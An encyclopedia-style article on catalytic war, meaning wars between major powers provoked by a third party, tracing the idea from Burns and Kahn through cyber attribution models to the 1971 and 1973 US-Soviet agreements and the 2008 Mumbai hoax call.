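# Catalytic war: third parties provoking conflict between major powers

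## What catalytic war means and where the idea came from

A catalytic war is a war between two powers that a third party, the catalyst, deliberately provokes for its own purposes. The catalyst may be a state or a private group. The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst speeds up a reaction without being consumed. Hayes (2018) points out in *Non-State Terrorism and Inadvertent Nuclear War* that a tiny amount is often enough. Applying the term to war assumes that the catalyst can be far weaker than the powers it sets against each other, and that it will come through their war in better shape than they do.

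American strategists took up the idea in the late 1950s. They wanted to know how a nuclear war might begin if neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted one. One possibility was that a malicious outsider would provoke it.

### The nuclear setting around 1960

By then each of the two powers could kill tens of millions of the other's people. The mathematician Donald Brennan wrote the opening essay of *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of the journal *Daedalus* that became an early handbook of the field. He cited a hypothetical attack, prepared for congressional hearings in 1959, in which 263 bombs hit the United States and killed an estimated 50 million people. Each side relied on deterrence, the threat to answer such an attack with another.

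That threat depends on the weapons that would remain after a first strike. Brennan distinguished a first-strike force, which a surprise attack could largely destroy, from a second-strike force, whose weapons would survive because they are under concrete, constantly moving or hidden at sea. A government with a vulnerable force has a reason to launch on warning, which means firing as soon as its sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has landed. A government with a second-strike force can absorb the attack, find out who launched it and then decide how to respond. This difference matters a great deal for catalytic war because a third party's deception has to last only until the victim fires.

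Mutual fear could make it easier for a third party to provoke a war. The economist Thomas Schelling had described a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", in which each side thinks of striking first only because it suspects that the other is thinking the same. Neither side needs to want war, so people worried that a small outside provocation might be enough to start one.

The last factor was the expected spread of nuclear weapons. Britain already had them, France tested its first in 1960, and American analysts expected China to follow. They called this the "Nth country" problem. More nuclear states meant more quarrels that could turn nuclear and more governments with the means to start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union.

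### Burns, Kahn and the two kinds of catalyst

The oldest work with the term in its title appears to be *The Rationale of Catalytic War*, a 20-page monograph by Arthur Lee Burns, published by Princeton's Center of International Studies in 1959. The annotated bibliography in Daedalus summarises it as a study of "mischief-making by a third nuclear power". Burns concluded that a catalytic war "brought about by double deception" would become notably less likely if the major powers gave each other open access to their warning systems. "Double deception" suggests that the catalyst makes each power believe the other has struck, which would fail if each could check the other's radar data. In another paper of the same year, Burns distinguished full membership of the "nuclear club" from the mere capacity to trigger a war, which a state might have without being able to fight a nuclear war itself.

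It is uncertain whether Burns coined the term. Herman Kahn, the strategist who did most to spread it, wrote in 1960 of the concept "as it is usually discussed", so it must already have been in circulation. Kobe (1962) treated the concept formally in *A theory of catalytic war*.

Kahn's own account stands in his essay for the Daedalus issue, where he listed five ways in which a war could start:

1. Accidental war, through a false alarm, an unauthorised act, a mechanical or human error, or a chain of precautions that each side mistakes for preparations to attack.
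2. The "rationality of irrationality", in which both sides commit themselves to standing firm, as in the game of "Chicken", and neither gives way in time.
3. Calculation, in which a government decides that war is the least bad of its choices.
4. Escalation, in which a crisis or limited war grows in violence or draws in more parties.
5. Catalytic war.

Kahn listed them roughly from most to least probable, in his own estimate, and put catalytic war last. He thought the usual version implausible, mainly because he expected both superpowers to build slow-reacting systems with many checks.

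In the usual version, the third party is what Kahn called an ambitious third nation. A state ranked third, fourth or fifth in the world gets the top two to destroy each other and so moves up two places. Kahn considered a desperate third nation, one that believes only a wider war can solve its problem, much more likely and more important. He imagined India losing a war against China, deciding that an American strike on China and Russia would save it, and trying to bring one about by any means it could. He also imagined the reverse, in which a hard-pressed China tells Moscow that it will attack the United States the next day and that the Russians may as well join in, since the Americans will hit them anyway.

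In the Chinese example, the catalyst openly announces what it will do and leaves its ally to conclude that neutrality is more dangerous than war. Kahn's account therefore includes catalysts that use no deception, whereas much of the later literature treats catalytic war as a problem of forged evidence and mistaken identity.

Kahn then tried a wider definition, which included any use of military or diplomatic power to embroil larger nations or widen a conflict. Under that definition, the First World War was catalytic because Serbia and Austria set it off. But small states routinely pull their allies into disputes, and if every such case is catalytic, the term means little more than that alliances exist. The narrower definition, in which the third party intends to bring about the war between the larger powers, is the useful one.

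Kahn returned to the subject in *Thinking about the Unthinkable*. The passage reprinted as Kahn (1962), in *Some Problems in the Near Future*, lists ten dangers of a world in which many states have nuclear weapons, and the tenth is "Catalytic and Anonymous War". In his first example, missiles from submarines of the Polaris type, the American vessels that could fire nuclear missiles from under water, destroy two of a nation's cities. Several nations own such submarines, and nothing shows whose these were. Kahn argued that an obvious suspect would make things worse, because a third power could attack at less risk to itself if it knew the suspect would be blamed. His second example is the suitcase bomb, a nuclear weapon small enough to carry, which a private group might use to start a war between two nations. He wrote that if trade in nuclear components for peaceful purposes brought the price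 of a weapon down to about $100,000, a determined member of the middle class could save up for one.

Kahn's heading pairs anonymous attack with catalytic war, which are related but different. An attack is anonymous when the victim cannot tell who carried it out. It produces a catalytic war only if the victim then strikes the wrong party, as the attacker hoped.

Specialists recognised catalytic war as a possibility but gave it little attention, though the spread of nuclear weapons gave people a reason to keep considering it. *A Paradigm for the 1965-1975 Strategic Debate* (Kahn, 1963), a report that Kahn edited for the Pentagon, drew on more or less formal polls of American analysts about the most likely ways for a thermonuclear war to start. Their approximate list had six entries: inadvertent war, a calculated Soviet strike and a calculated American strike, each either in a very tense crisis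 or in normal times. Catalytic war was not on the list. By the report's estimate, the profession had spent about 90 per cent of its attention in the 1950s on a Soviet strike out of the blue and most of the rest on inadvertent war in normal times.

### An awkward place among unintended wars

A catalytic war is deliberate for the catalyst and unwanted by at least one of the powers that fight it. One of them may welcome the pretext, but if both did, the catalyst would have changed little more than the war's timing. This mix of intentions makes it hard for writers to classify catalytic war as intended or unintended. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence, groups catalytic escalation with accidental and inadvertent escalation as "unintentional". Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, describes deliberate action by a third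 party or non-state actor and the "accidental" nuclear confrontation it might catalyse. Both descriptions are accurate from the point of view of the powers that end up fighting, but not for the catalyst, who planned the conflict.

Herbert Lin, a physicist who directed studies of cyber conflict at the US National Academies, avoided the difficulty by giving catalysis a class of its own. Lin, in *Escalation Dynamics and Conflict Termination in Cyberspace*, published in 2012, sorted escalation into four types according to what the actors meant to happen:

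- Deliberate escalation: a party to the conflict raises its level on purpose, for instance to gain an advantage or to avoid defeat.
- Inadvertent escalation: a party acts on purpose but does not expect the other side to see the act as escalation. Nation A does X and expects the mild response Y. Nation B sees X as a major step and answers with the far more violent Z.
- Accidental escalation: an operation has direct effects that nobody ordered. A weapon hits the wrong target, or a unit acts without authority.
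- Catalytic escalation: a third party succeeds in provoking two others into conflict.

Lin illustrates the last with a simple false flag, an act staged so that someone else gets the blame. Party C attacks Party A and makes the attack appear to come from Party B. A retaliates against B, which has done nothing and so concludes that it is the victim of unprovoked aggression. From then on, A and B are both responding to real attacks, and C doesn't have to do anything more.

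Lin also loosened the category when he applied it to computer networks. His two parties need not be major powers, and the conflict between them may stay far below the level of war. He thought the anonymity of cyber operations might make false flags easier to stage than with physical weapons, but he did not regard attribution, or finding out who was responsible, as hopeless. Technical attribution uses only the traces an operation leaves. All-source attribution adds all other available information, such as intercepted messages, human informants and knowledge of who had a motive, and it yields a judgment rather than a proof. Lin thought attribution virtually impossible only when most or all of the obstacles coincide: new techniques, no forensic mistakes, perfect secrecy, no visible motive, and a victim that has to respond before it can investigate. Such a combination is rare. The need to respond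 quickly most resembles the older nuclear problem, since launch on warning leaves almost no time for an inquiry.

Catalytic and accidental war can be impossible to tell apart for the people who have to act. In the Daedalus essay, Kahn imagined an American Polaris submarine that fires missiles at the United States by mistake. Moscow sees the explosions, cannot tell where the missiles came from, and may decide that waiting is too dangerous. The damage would look the same as that to the two cities in his 1962 book, and in the first hour Washington and Moscow might not know whether a crew or machine had failed or an enemy had chosen the target. The remedies still differ, because better safeguards on American missiles would prevent the mistaken launch but would not stop a foreign submarine.

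A war started by an insider counts as accidental. Kahn discussed *Red Alert*, a novel in which an American general orders his bombers to attack Russia. The general starts the war on purpose, but his act is unauthorised rather than catalytic because he belongs to one of the two powers.

### Proxies, baiters and patrons

Catalytic war differs from related ideas such as proxy war. In a proxy war, a major power arms a weaker party to fight its rival and hopes to keep its own forces out of the fighting, as the United States did when it armed Afghan insurgents against Soviet troops in the 1980s. In a catalytic war, a third party, usually weaker than the major powers, tries to get them to fight each other directly.

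"Bait and bleed", a term associated with the political scientist John Mearsheimer, is closer to catalytic war. A state lures two rivals into a long war so that they exhaust each other while it keeps its strength. Kahn's ambitious third nation does this, with nuclear weapons in the background. His desperate nation, India in his example, wants to be rescued and has no interest in ruining the United States. Bait and bleed is therefore only one motive for starting a catalytic war.

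Kahn's 1962 list of dangers separates catalytic war from the "agent-provocateur" problem, which comes just before it, in ninth place. A large power that wants to attack a small one needs an excuse, and a small state without nuclear weapons can hardly look threatening enough to provide one. Once the small state has such weapons, the large power can arrange or fake the launch of one of the small state's missiles, then issue ultimatums or disarm it by force, perhaps with wide approval. This false flag involves no third party, since the power that stages the incident wants to fight the war itself.

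Catalytic war is most easily confused with the "catalytic" nuclear posture, one of three postures that Narang (2010), in *Posturing for Peace*, identified among regional powers. Under assured retaliation, a state promises to answer a nuclear attack in kind. Under asymmetric escalation, it threatens to use nuclear weapons first, against a conventional invasion. A catalytic posture is "designed to prompt the intervention of a patron", according to an Arms Control Wonk review (2015) of Narang's later book. The review lists South Africa, Israel and Pakistan as states that began with this posture. Pakistan moved to asymmetric escalation in 1998.

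A catalytic posture somewhat resembles the strategy of Kahn's desperate nation, because a weak state uses a nuclear danger to move a strong one. But the aim is usually the opposite. The weak state wants its patron to step in, often by diplomacy, and end the crisis on tolerable terms. It gains nothing from a war between its patron and another great power, and would probably be among the first to suffer from one. The posture becomes an attempt at catalytic war only if the weak state intends its patron to fight a rival major power.

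### When the third party did not mean it

The definition depends on the third party's purpose, which makes one case hard to classify. In a 2010 article, *After a Terrorist Nuclear Attack*, Robert Ayson asked whether a terrorist bomb could lead to a nuclear war between states. In a sentence that Hayes quotes, he thought it "just possible" that such an attack "could precipitate a chain of events" ending in a massive nuclear exchange. The terrorists in this scenario need not have intended that exchange and may have wanted only to destroy a city.

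Hayes describes how the explosion might lead to war. Each nuclear state responds partly according to how it expects the others to interpret its response, and those expectations may not match. One government might raise the alert level of its forces as a precaution. A rival that is already tense might see the alert but not the reason for it, and raise its own. An early warning system may trip at the wrong moment, or leaders short of time may misjudge what they see. The third party's action could then draw two powers into a war that neither wanted.

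This is an inadvertent war with an outside trigger rather than a catalytic war in the sense that Burns and Kahn gave the term. Hayes, whose title refers to inadvertent war, largely treats it that way. The chemical analogy still fits, because a catalyst has no intentions, so Ayson's subtitle is accurate in referring to "catalytic effects".

If the same group had set off the same bomb in the same city to make Russia and the United States fight, that would be a catalytic war in the full sense. The difference in purpose matters in practice because it affects how the attacker behaves. A group that never sought a war between states has no particular need to frame anybody and may claim the attack within hours, which would help to calm things down. A catalyst has every reason to stay silent, plant evidence against the expected suspect and wait for a crisis in which the victim will believe it. Investigators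 might need months to establish the group's purpose, and neither government could count on having that long.

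## Could a third party succeed? The argument and its weak points

The argument that a third party could set two nuclear powers fighting has five premises, and all of them must hold in the same episode:

1. Some third party would gain from the war.
2. It can stage a convincing provocation.
3. The victim blames the wrong power.
4. The victim retaliates before finding out the truth.
5. The catalyst escapes the consequences.

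These premises describe a catalyst that works by deception. A catalyst that acts openly, like the hard-pressed China in Kahn's example, only needs its ally to prefer war to neutrality. The premises also conflict, because a strong motive makes deception harder. A state with an obvious reason to want the war is an obvious suspect once it starts.

### Who would gain from the war

Strategists usually assumed that a third party would provoke a war to gain relative power, as Kahn's ambitious third nation hopes to do. Kobe formalized this argument in an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution. For each country he derived five matrices, or tables of values, which Hayes lists as suspicion, retaliation, destruction, the utility of a catalytic war, and casualties. They roughly follow the course of such a war, in which governments suspect someone, strike and destroy, and the catalyst's gain depends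 on what everyone has left. Kobe concluded that a small state could come out ahead.

The catalyst gains only relative to its rivals. If it loses a tenth of its people and they lose two-thirds of theirs, it rises in rank, but a government that cares more about its citizens' lives than about its rank has no reason to want that war. The formal version of the argument also shows how much the catalyst's advantage depends on avoiding suspicion. If the victims suspect it, they may strike it as well, and the advantage disappears.

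The motive is easier to believe in a state that is already losing, because its alternative to a wider war is defeat rather than peace. The European version involved a small national nuclear force, such as the one France was building in the early 1960s. If the Soviet army invaded Western Europe and Washington hesitated, a European government could try to force the United States to fight by firing its own few weapons at Soviet cities. Moscow might then strike the United States, either because it took the missiles for American ones or because it expected American missiles to follow. Washington might foresee this and strike first.

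The hesitation was plausible enough. In *On Escalation and Deterrence* (1961), a paper written under a Navy contract, the MIT political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool said that European doubts about American willingness to invite nuclear destruction "are not ridiculous". But his reasoning also counts against the trigger. He expected a superpower to accept the loss of its allies' territory rather than bring thermonuclear bombs on itself. Washington would have had strong reason to tell Moscow that it had not fired, and Moscow could have confined its reply to the country that had. The European government would then have lost its cities without drawing the United States into the war.

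Much less is required for the trigger to work as a deterrent, because a Soviet planner only had to think American involvement was possible. A government that builds a force for deterrence also hopes never to use it. European governments therefore had a believable motive for threatening a catalytic war, but a weaker one for starting it.

### Staging a convincing provocation

Thomas Schelling complained that novelists had been more explicit than analysts about how a small event might become a large war. *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (Schelling 1960) summarizes the plot of Nevil Shute's *On the Beach*. Albania bombs Naples, someone unknown bombs Tel Aviv, and the British and Americans make gestures at Cairo, which responds by bombing Washington. The Americans then retaliate against Russia. Russia and China also already want a war with each other. Schelling thought the plot made disaster too easy,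 since with so many causes of war present, almost any combination of them would lead to it.

A real catalyst may have only one bomb or a handful. A superpower that had decided on nuclear war would have strong reasons to fire a great many at once, because a single explosion would leave the victim's forces intact and its leaders furious. The size of the attack is therefore evidence about who carried it out.

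An example with invented numbers shows how strong that evidence can be. Before considering the attack's scale, the victim thinks its rival is 99 times likelier than a third party to be responsible. The rival would use a single weapon in 1% of its attacks and launch a full-scale strike in the rest, while a third party with one bomb would always use a single weapon. A single explosion is therefore 100 times likelier in an attack by the third party than in one by the rival. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the rival is responsible fall from 99 to 1 to 99 to 100, which lowers the probability from 99% to about 50%.

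Now suppose the third party has no bomb but can fake the warning of a full-scale attack. The rival would produce that warning in 99% of its attacks, so the warning hardly helps to tell the suspects apart, and the rival's probability stays at 99%. But the victim can check the warning. Suppose each check would miss a real attack 1% of the time and never finds one when there is none. Each check that finds nothing then divides the odds of a real attack by 100.

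| What the victim has seen | Odds, rival to third party | Probability that it is the rival |
|---|---|---|
| No details yet | 99 to 1 | 99% |
| One real explosion | 0.99 to 1 | about 50% |
| Faked warning of a full-scale attack | 98 to 1 | 99% |
| The same warning, and one check finds nothing | 0.98 to 1 | about 50% |
| The same warning, and two checks find nothing | 0.0098 to 1 | about 1% |

A faked small attack is unconvincing, and a faked large one fails quickly if the victim has time to check it. The checks must be independent to count separately. Two screens fed by the same computer amount to one check, and checks that use separate sensors both fail if a forger has corrupted both sensors. The simplest check is to wait until the warheads should have landed, but launch on warning rules this out because it means retaliating before then.

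The assumption that a rival would use a single weapon in only 1% of its attacks suits peacetime better than war. Pool imagined a side that is losing a conventional war firing "a few sample tactical nuclear weapons" to force a settlement. Once a rival might plausibly do that, a lone explosion is weaker evidence of a third party. If the rival would use a single weapon in 20% of its attacks, the probability that it was responsible is still about 95% after the explosion. A catalyst would therefore do best to wait for a war or a severe crisis.

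### Blaming the wrong power

Governments also have intelligence services, which look at much more than the size of an attack. In *Escalation and Nuclear Option*, a RAND Corporation study, Brodie thought it "entirely reasonable" to assume that one can usually tell an accidental outbreak from a deliberate attack. Catalytic war is a harder case because a catalytic attack, unlike an accident, is planned to look like something else.

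Computer attacks have given investigators more practice with this problem than nuclear weapons have. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) recount a case in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* from 1998, when the Pentagon found intruders in military networks while it was preparing for possible action against Iraq. The attacks came through Abu Dhabi. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. They weren't trying to frame anyone, but the crisis had made Iraq the natural suspect.

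The same article presents a mathematical model of how suspicion affects deterrence, with one defender and several potential attackers. Chance may give one attacker an opportunity to strike, and that attacker decides whether to take it. The defender then sees a signal, which is all the evidence it has about whether an attack took place and who was behind it. The signal can be a false alarm, miss a real attack, or point to the wrong attacker. Finally, the defender decides whom, if anyone, to punish.

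The results depend on two rules. The defender retaliates against a suspect when *y* > 1 − β, where β is the probability that the suspect is guilty, *y* is the benefit of punishing the guilty party, and the loss from punishing an innocent party is set at 1. An attacker strikes when its gain exceeds the increase in its own risk of retaliation, with the loss from suffering retaliation also set at 1.

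Suppose North Korea becomes more aggressive. After any attack it detects, the defender suspects North Korea more and everyone else less. The others therefore face less retaliation and attack more often. This increase is limited because suspicion depends on how often each attacker strikes relative to the others. If every attacker doubled its rate of attack, none would look more innocent than before.

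Baliga and colleagues then let one attacker imitate the others. It prefers to imitate those that are aggressive, easy to imitate, and easy to detect and identify when they do attack, since evidence pointing to them is the most believable. According to American authorities, the Russian military intelligence agency GRU posed as such an attacker when it used North Korean internet addresses in its cyberattack on the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics.

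In this model, several improvements in attribution help the defender. Fewer false alarms always strengthen deterrence. Detecting more attacks also strengthens it if the defender can correctly trace the newly detected ones or if its ability to identify attackers is unaffected. The defender is better off missing an attack entirely than detecting it but being too unsure who did it to respond, because the ambiguous evidence makes other cases harder to judge.

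Improving attribution by detecting more attacks does harm when the additional attacks are hard to trace. In one numerical example, Iran starts to detect every Israeli attack, but a third of them appear to come from Saudi Arabia. Iran no longer trusts evidence against Saudi Arabia, so Saudi Arabia attacks more. This weakens the evidence against Israel. Iran then retaliates against neither, and both attack at every opportunity.

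Trying to be more certain about who attacked can also make attacks more likely. In another illustration, evidence of North Korean servers appears three-quarters of the time when North Korea has attacked and a quarter of the time when nobody has. The United States retaliates two-thirds of the time when it sees this evidence, and North Korea attacks a quarter of the time. American analysts then learn to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses, though they find it in only a quarter of its attacks. When they see the servers without the code, they suspect a false alarm, and the United States retaliates only a third of the time. North Korea then attacks a third of the time.

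These results concern attackers who want to avoid punishment. In the model, no attacker gains when another suffers retaliation, but a catalyst attacks in order to provoke that retaliation. If the defender does nothing, a hacker posing as North Korea has succeeded, but a catalyst has failed. Doubt about who attacked therefore weakens deterrence but makes a catalytic war harder to start. Baliga and colleagues suggest that fear of false flags helps explain American reluctance to retaliate for cyberattacks traced to China. The same reluctance would hinder anyone trying to start a war between the two countries.

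Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, found that a defender who cannot attribute attacks perfectly can sometimes still deter an attacker by signalling its capacity to retaliate. But a catalyst that expects the retaliation to fall on someone else would welcome that signal.

Mistaken nuclear retaliation against a major power would be so disastrous that *y* should be very small. If *y* were 0.05, the defender would fire only when more than 95% sure. In the invented example, the faked warning would make the defender that sure until the first check found nothing, but one explosion in peacetime would not.

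### Retaliating before finding out

The model gives the defender one decision and no option to wait for more evidence. Schelling treated that option as central to the problem. "Accidents do not cause war," he wrote. "Decisions cause war." A false alarm or a third party's mischief matters only if it makes someone decide to fire, and he found it hard to see why anyone would unless acting quickly gave an advantage. If a government gains nothing by striking an hour early and loses nothing by striking an hour late, it can wait to see whether a war is under way.

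When acting quickly gives an advantage, ordinary deterrence can make things worse. Although the prospect of retaliation discourages a government from starting a war, the prospect of being struck first encourages it to hurry. A government deceived by a forgery might then see firing as the cautious choice, because it would expect the alternative to be a worse war rather than peace.

Schelling's remedy was a second-strike force. Spending on better radar gives the victim a few more minutes, but it must still use them to choose between risking a war by mistake and risking the loss of its force. Spending on protected or mobile missiles removes the need to choose so fast. A rival who knows that the victim can wait is also less afraid of a hasty attack, and so can wait as well. Some measures that look dangerous, such as keeping armed bombers in the air, may help for the same reason. Airborne bombers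 could mean more accidents, but an accident is less likely to lead to war when part of the force is already safe.

The two governments can also talk. They might not establish at once whether a third party had caused an incident, but each could show that it was not treating the incident as the start of a war, which is the reaction the third party would need. If both have already raised their alert levels, the first to stand down exposes itself. Schelling therefore wanted them to work out in advance how to stand down together.

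In practice, commanders have paused when warnings suggested an attack. Goldstein and Miller, in *Accidental War*, quote an April 1962 New York Times report about an alert on 24 November 1961, when for four minutes it seemed that the United States might be under nuclear attack. An electronic system had failed at the North American air defence command. Crews rushed bombers loaded with hydrogen bombs to runways around the world, but the commander of the bomber force suspected a signal failure and did not alert the president. A third party faking an attack warning would have met the same suspicion.

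Even if the missiles can survive an attack, a government needs its leaders, computers and communication lines to order retaliation, and these may be easier to destroy than the weapons. According to a New York Review of Books review of two books from the 1980s, John Steinbruner, a specialist in nuclear command, thought the command system so vulnerable to a first blow that American forces were "primed to go—massively". If he was right, the pressure to act quickly remained after the weapons that first caused it were gone. The same review cites Stephen Meyer, a consultant to the CIA and the Defense Department, as saying that Soviet forces were on lower alert and that most of the Soviet military could not go to war at a moment's notice. If so, the Soviet Union would have been hard to rush into war.

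### Escaping the consequences

A catalyst that succeeds must still live with the war's effects. Wind carries radioactive fallout across borders, and in *On the Beach* it eventually kills the people of Australia, who took no part in the war. By the 1980s, people also feared nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests far from the fighting. Even in a milder outcome, the catalyst would lose its trade with two of the world's largest economies.

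Investigators may also discover the plot later. Iran spent more than a year blaming faulty parts, incompetence and domestic sabotage for the failure of its centrifuges before European researchers uncovered Stuxnet, the program responsible. A supposed lone Romanian hacker took the blame for the 2016 theft of Democratic Party files until American authorities traced it to Russian security agencies. After a nuclear explosion, laboratories can sometimes use the debris to narrow down where the bomb's material was made. The people who carried out the plot can also reveal it.

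Both limited and all-out war are therefore risky for the catalyst. After a limited war, the surviving governments could investigate who provoked it and would have the weapons and motive to retaliate. A war that destroyed both governments might leave nobody to take revenge, but it would also expose the catalyst to the worst fallout and famine.

The risk of being discovered and punished should discourage a government that wants its country to survive. It should matter much less to a state that expects to be destroyed anyway, or to a small group with no territory and no wish to survive. These catalysts are the hardest to deter, but they are also likely to have the fewest means, perhaps a single bomb, so their imitation of a major power's attack would probably be the least convincing. Punishing a catalyst discovered late doesn't help the victims, because missiles can't be recalled after launch.

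### Why strategists worried more about other paths

Pool wrote that discussions of nuclear war concentrated on a deliberate strike, and that writers sometimes added accidental war, catalytic war and escalation from limited conflict "as afterthoughts". He objected to the neglect of escalation, which he considered by far the most important case, but did not argue that catalytic war also deserved more attention.

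His reason was that neither superpower could hope to escape unacceptable damage, so neither would use strategic weapons except under a sense of overwhelming danger. That sense was most likely to come from a smaller war that was going badly. The losing side would escalate as long as it thought doing so would leave it better off, and its opponent, expecting this, might escalate first. This can happen without an outsider deceiving anyone. Both governments know who the enemy is, and more accurate information might only confirm that the losing side has a reason to escalate.

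Henry Rowen, a former president of RAND, reached a similar judgment in 1985, when he wrote on catalytic war for *Hawks, Doves, and Owls*, a Harvard study of how to avoid nuclear war. A 1985 Kirkus review lists the study's paths to war as surprise attack and pre-emption, accident, escalation, and catalysis by a third party. According to The New York Review of Books, Rowen did not consider the catalytic path likely, whether it began with a third country's dispute or with terrorists, and saw a clear common interest between the superpowers. His judgment covered more than deliberate plots, since a superpower can be drawn into a client's dispute without the client having planned it.

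That common interest gives two governments good reason to stop and share what they know after an unexplained explosion. It protects them less when their forces are already fighting and each expects the other to escalate. A third party then needs to add only a final provocation, since the victim already has an obvious suspect and a reason to respond quickly.

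## What governments feared and what has happened

China, one of the new nuclear powers that American analysts had expected around 1960, tested its first bomb in 1964. By 1970 it was an enemy of the neighbouring Soviet Union, and their troops had fought on the border in March 1969. In November 1969 the United States and the Soviet Union opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), where Soviet diplomats soon proposed a common policy on attacks by third countries.

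### The Soviet proposal of 1970

Vladimir Semenov, who led the Soviet delegation, raised the matter in Vienna at the end of April 1970. His American counterpart, Gerard Smith, summarised Semenov's list in a telegram quoted in an editors' note to Smith's *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation* (1970). Semenov wanted measures against accidental and unauthorised launches, agreed steps to take after one, and ways to reduce the chance of war through "provocative attack by a third party". His only concrete example was a limit on where missile submarines could patrol. This limit might have helped with Kahn's anonymous submarine, because missiles launched from a forbidden area would seem less likely to be a superpower's. It could also have kept American submarines farther from Soviet targets.

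Washington was wary of joint arrangements. In May it had the delegation revise a draft statement to avoid any hint of joint systems for dealing with accidental or unauthorised launches, according to *The Launch on Warning Question in the First Phase of SALT* (Lambert, 1973). The paper is mainly about an argument over launch on warning, the practice that would most help a third party trying to provoke a war. Semenov had remarked that, thanks to early-warning systems, missile silos might be empty by the time an enemy struck them. Smith asked whether he meant that a government should fire on possibly fallible signals alone. Smith later quoted the US defence secretary, Melvin Laird, who had called launch on warning "very dangerous", and said he would welcome a similar Soviet statement. Semenov thanked him for the clarification, and another Soviet delegate later said that his side considered the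 question closed. The Soviet delegation sought protection against third-party provocation but did not disavow launch on warning.

In early July Semenov handed Smith a note at a concert. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, discussed it on 9 July with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kissinger said the note seemed "almost to suggest a form of alliance" against countries that had committed provocative acts. He expected little trouble over technical means for the two governments to notify each other about accidents. He was more concerned about the political effects of cooperation, which he thought would significantly change the postwar international order.

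Neither man mentioned China when they discussed the note, but Kissinger and Smith both wrote in their memoirs that they thought China was the target. They had reason to suspect this, because in August 1969 a Soviet diplomat in Washington had asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet strike on China's nuclear installations.

A pledge of joint action might have deterred a catalyst, since the two powers would have turned on it instead of on each other. But a superpower could also have used the pledge as an excuse to attack a smaller state, by staging a border clash or calling a real one a provocation, and then demanding the other's support. Nixon, who was starting to seek better relations with China, had little reason to promise Moscow such support.

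It is hard to tell how much the Soviet leaders wanted the clause. Dobrynin said that the delegation in Vienna had drafted it, that he had had doubts about it himself, and that it would not become a sticking point. But he also called an agreement on provocative attack the major political fact for the Soviet Union. Two days earlier, according to the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XII*, he had told Kissinger that Moscow had instructed Semenov to concentrate on provocative and accidental attacks for a while.

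On 20 July Kissinger offered to explore a limited technical agreement on matters that concerned only the two countries, such as unauthorised missile launches and mass flights of bombers. He wanted to separate these from issues affecting third countries, including Semenov's note.

### The agreements of 1971 and 1973

The two delegations set up working groups. One dealt with exchanging information after a nuclear incident and the other with improving the hotline between Washington and Moscow, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Their work produced two agreements, which the governments signed on 30 September 1971.

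The agreement on nuclear accidents contains no promise of joint action against anyone. In its introduction to the text, the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) mentions four possible triggers: technical malfunction, human failure, a misinterpreted incident and unauthorised action. It doesn't mention a third party's plot, but several of the duties would apply to one:

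- Each party must notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war.
- Each must also notify the other if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if it sees signs of interference with those systems, where this could create such a risk.
- In other unexplained nuclear incidents, each must act so as to reduce the chance that the other will misinterpret what it does. Either may ask the other for information.

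If a third party faked a missile attack, these duties would require the victim to talk to the suspect. This is less than Burns proposed in 1959, because it requires only a message, not open access to radar data. The suspect's denial would prove little, since a guilty government would also deny the attack. But the exchange would give the victim something to check and perhaps a reason to wait.

The Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, which Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in June 1973, covers crises involving third countries. Its fourth article requires the two governments to begin "urgent consultations" and make every effort to avert the danger whenever relations between them, or between either of them and another country, appear to involve a risk of nuclear conflict. They must do the same when a dispute between other countries appears to threaten a nuclear war involving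 the United States or the Soviet Union. The article therefore applies to a catalytic crisis even if nobody has identified the third party that provoked it. But consultation is the only specific step it requires, and another article preserves each side's right of self-defence and its obligations to its allies.

The agreement began as a Soviet proposal that the two powers renounce using nuclear weapons against each other. American officials feared that this would weaken the defence of Western Europe and leave China exposed, so they spent about a year diluting it. In his memoir *Years of Upheaval*, Kissinger doubted that the result had been worth the effort and considered the text only marginally useful.

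About four months after the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 brought them into a confrontation. Brezhnev proposed sending a joint force to the Middle East and warned that the Soviet Union might act alone. The United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide. The two governments exchanged messages, but they probably would have done so without the agreement. Neither Egypt nor Israel had set out to make them fight each other.

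### The telephone call of November 2008

The closest known case to a catalytic war between nuclear powers involved a telephone call. On 26 November 2008, gunmen began attacks in Mumbai that killed 171 people, according to news agencies at the time. India blamed Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group based in Pakistan. On 28 November, while the attacks continued, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax call claim* (2008) reports that the caller threatened military action unless Pakistan moved against those responsible.

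Pakistan's air force spent the next 24 hours on "highest alert" while the military watched for signs of an Indian attack, according to a Reuters report carried by RFE/RL. The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari* recounts that Pakistani officials said the air force also scrambled fighter jets, and that their government asked Western capitals to restrain India. These reports describe an alert of conventional forces. Pakistan's aircraft can carry nuclear weapons, but neither report indicates that Pakistan readied any.

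The caller also tried to reach the US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice. American officials made their usual checks and did not put him through. But Rice telephoned the real Mukherjee in the middle of the night to ask why he had threatened Pakistan. Mukherjee said later that he had first heard of the threatening call from "third countries" and had told both them and Pakistan that he had not made it.

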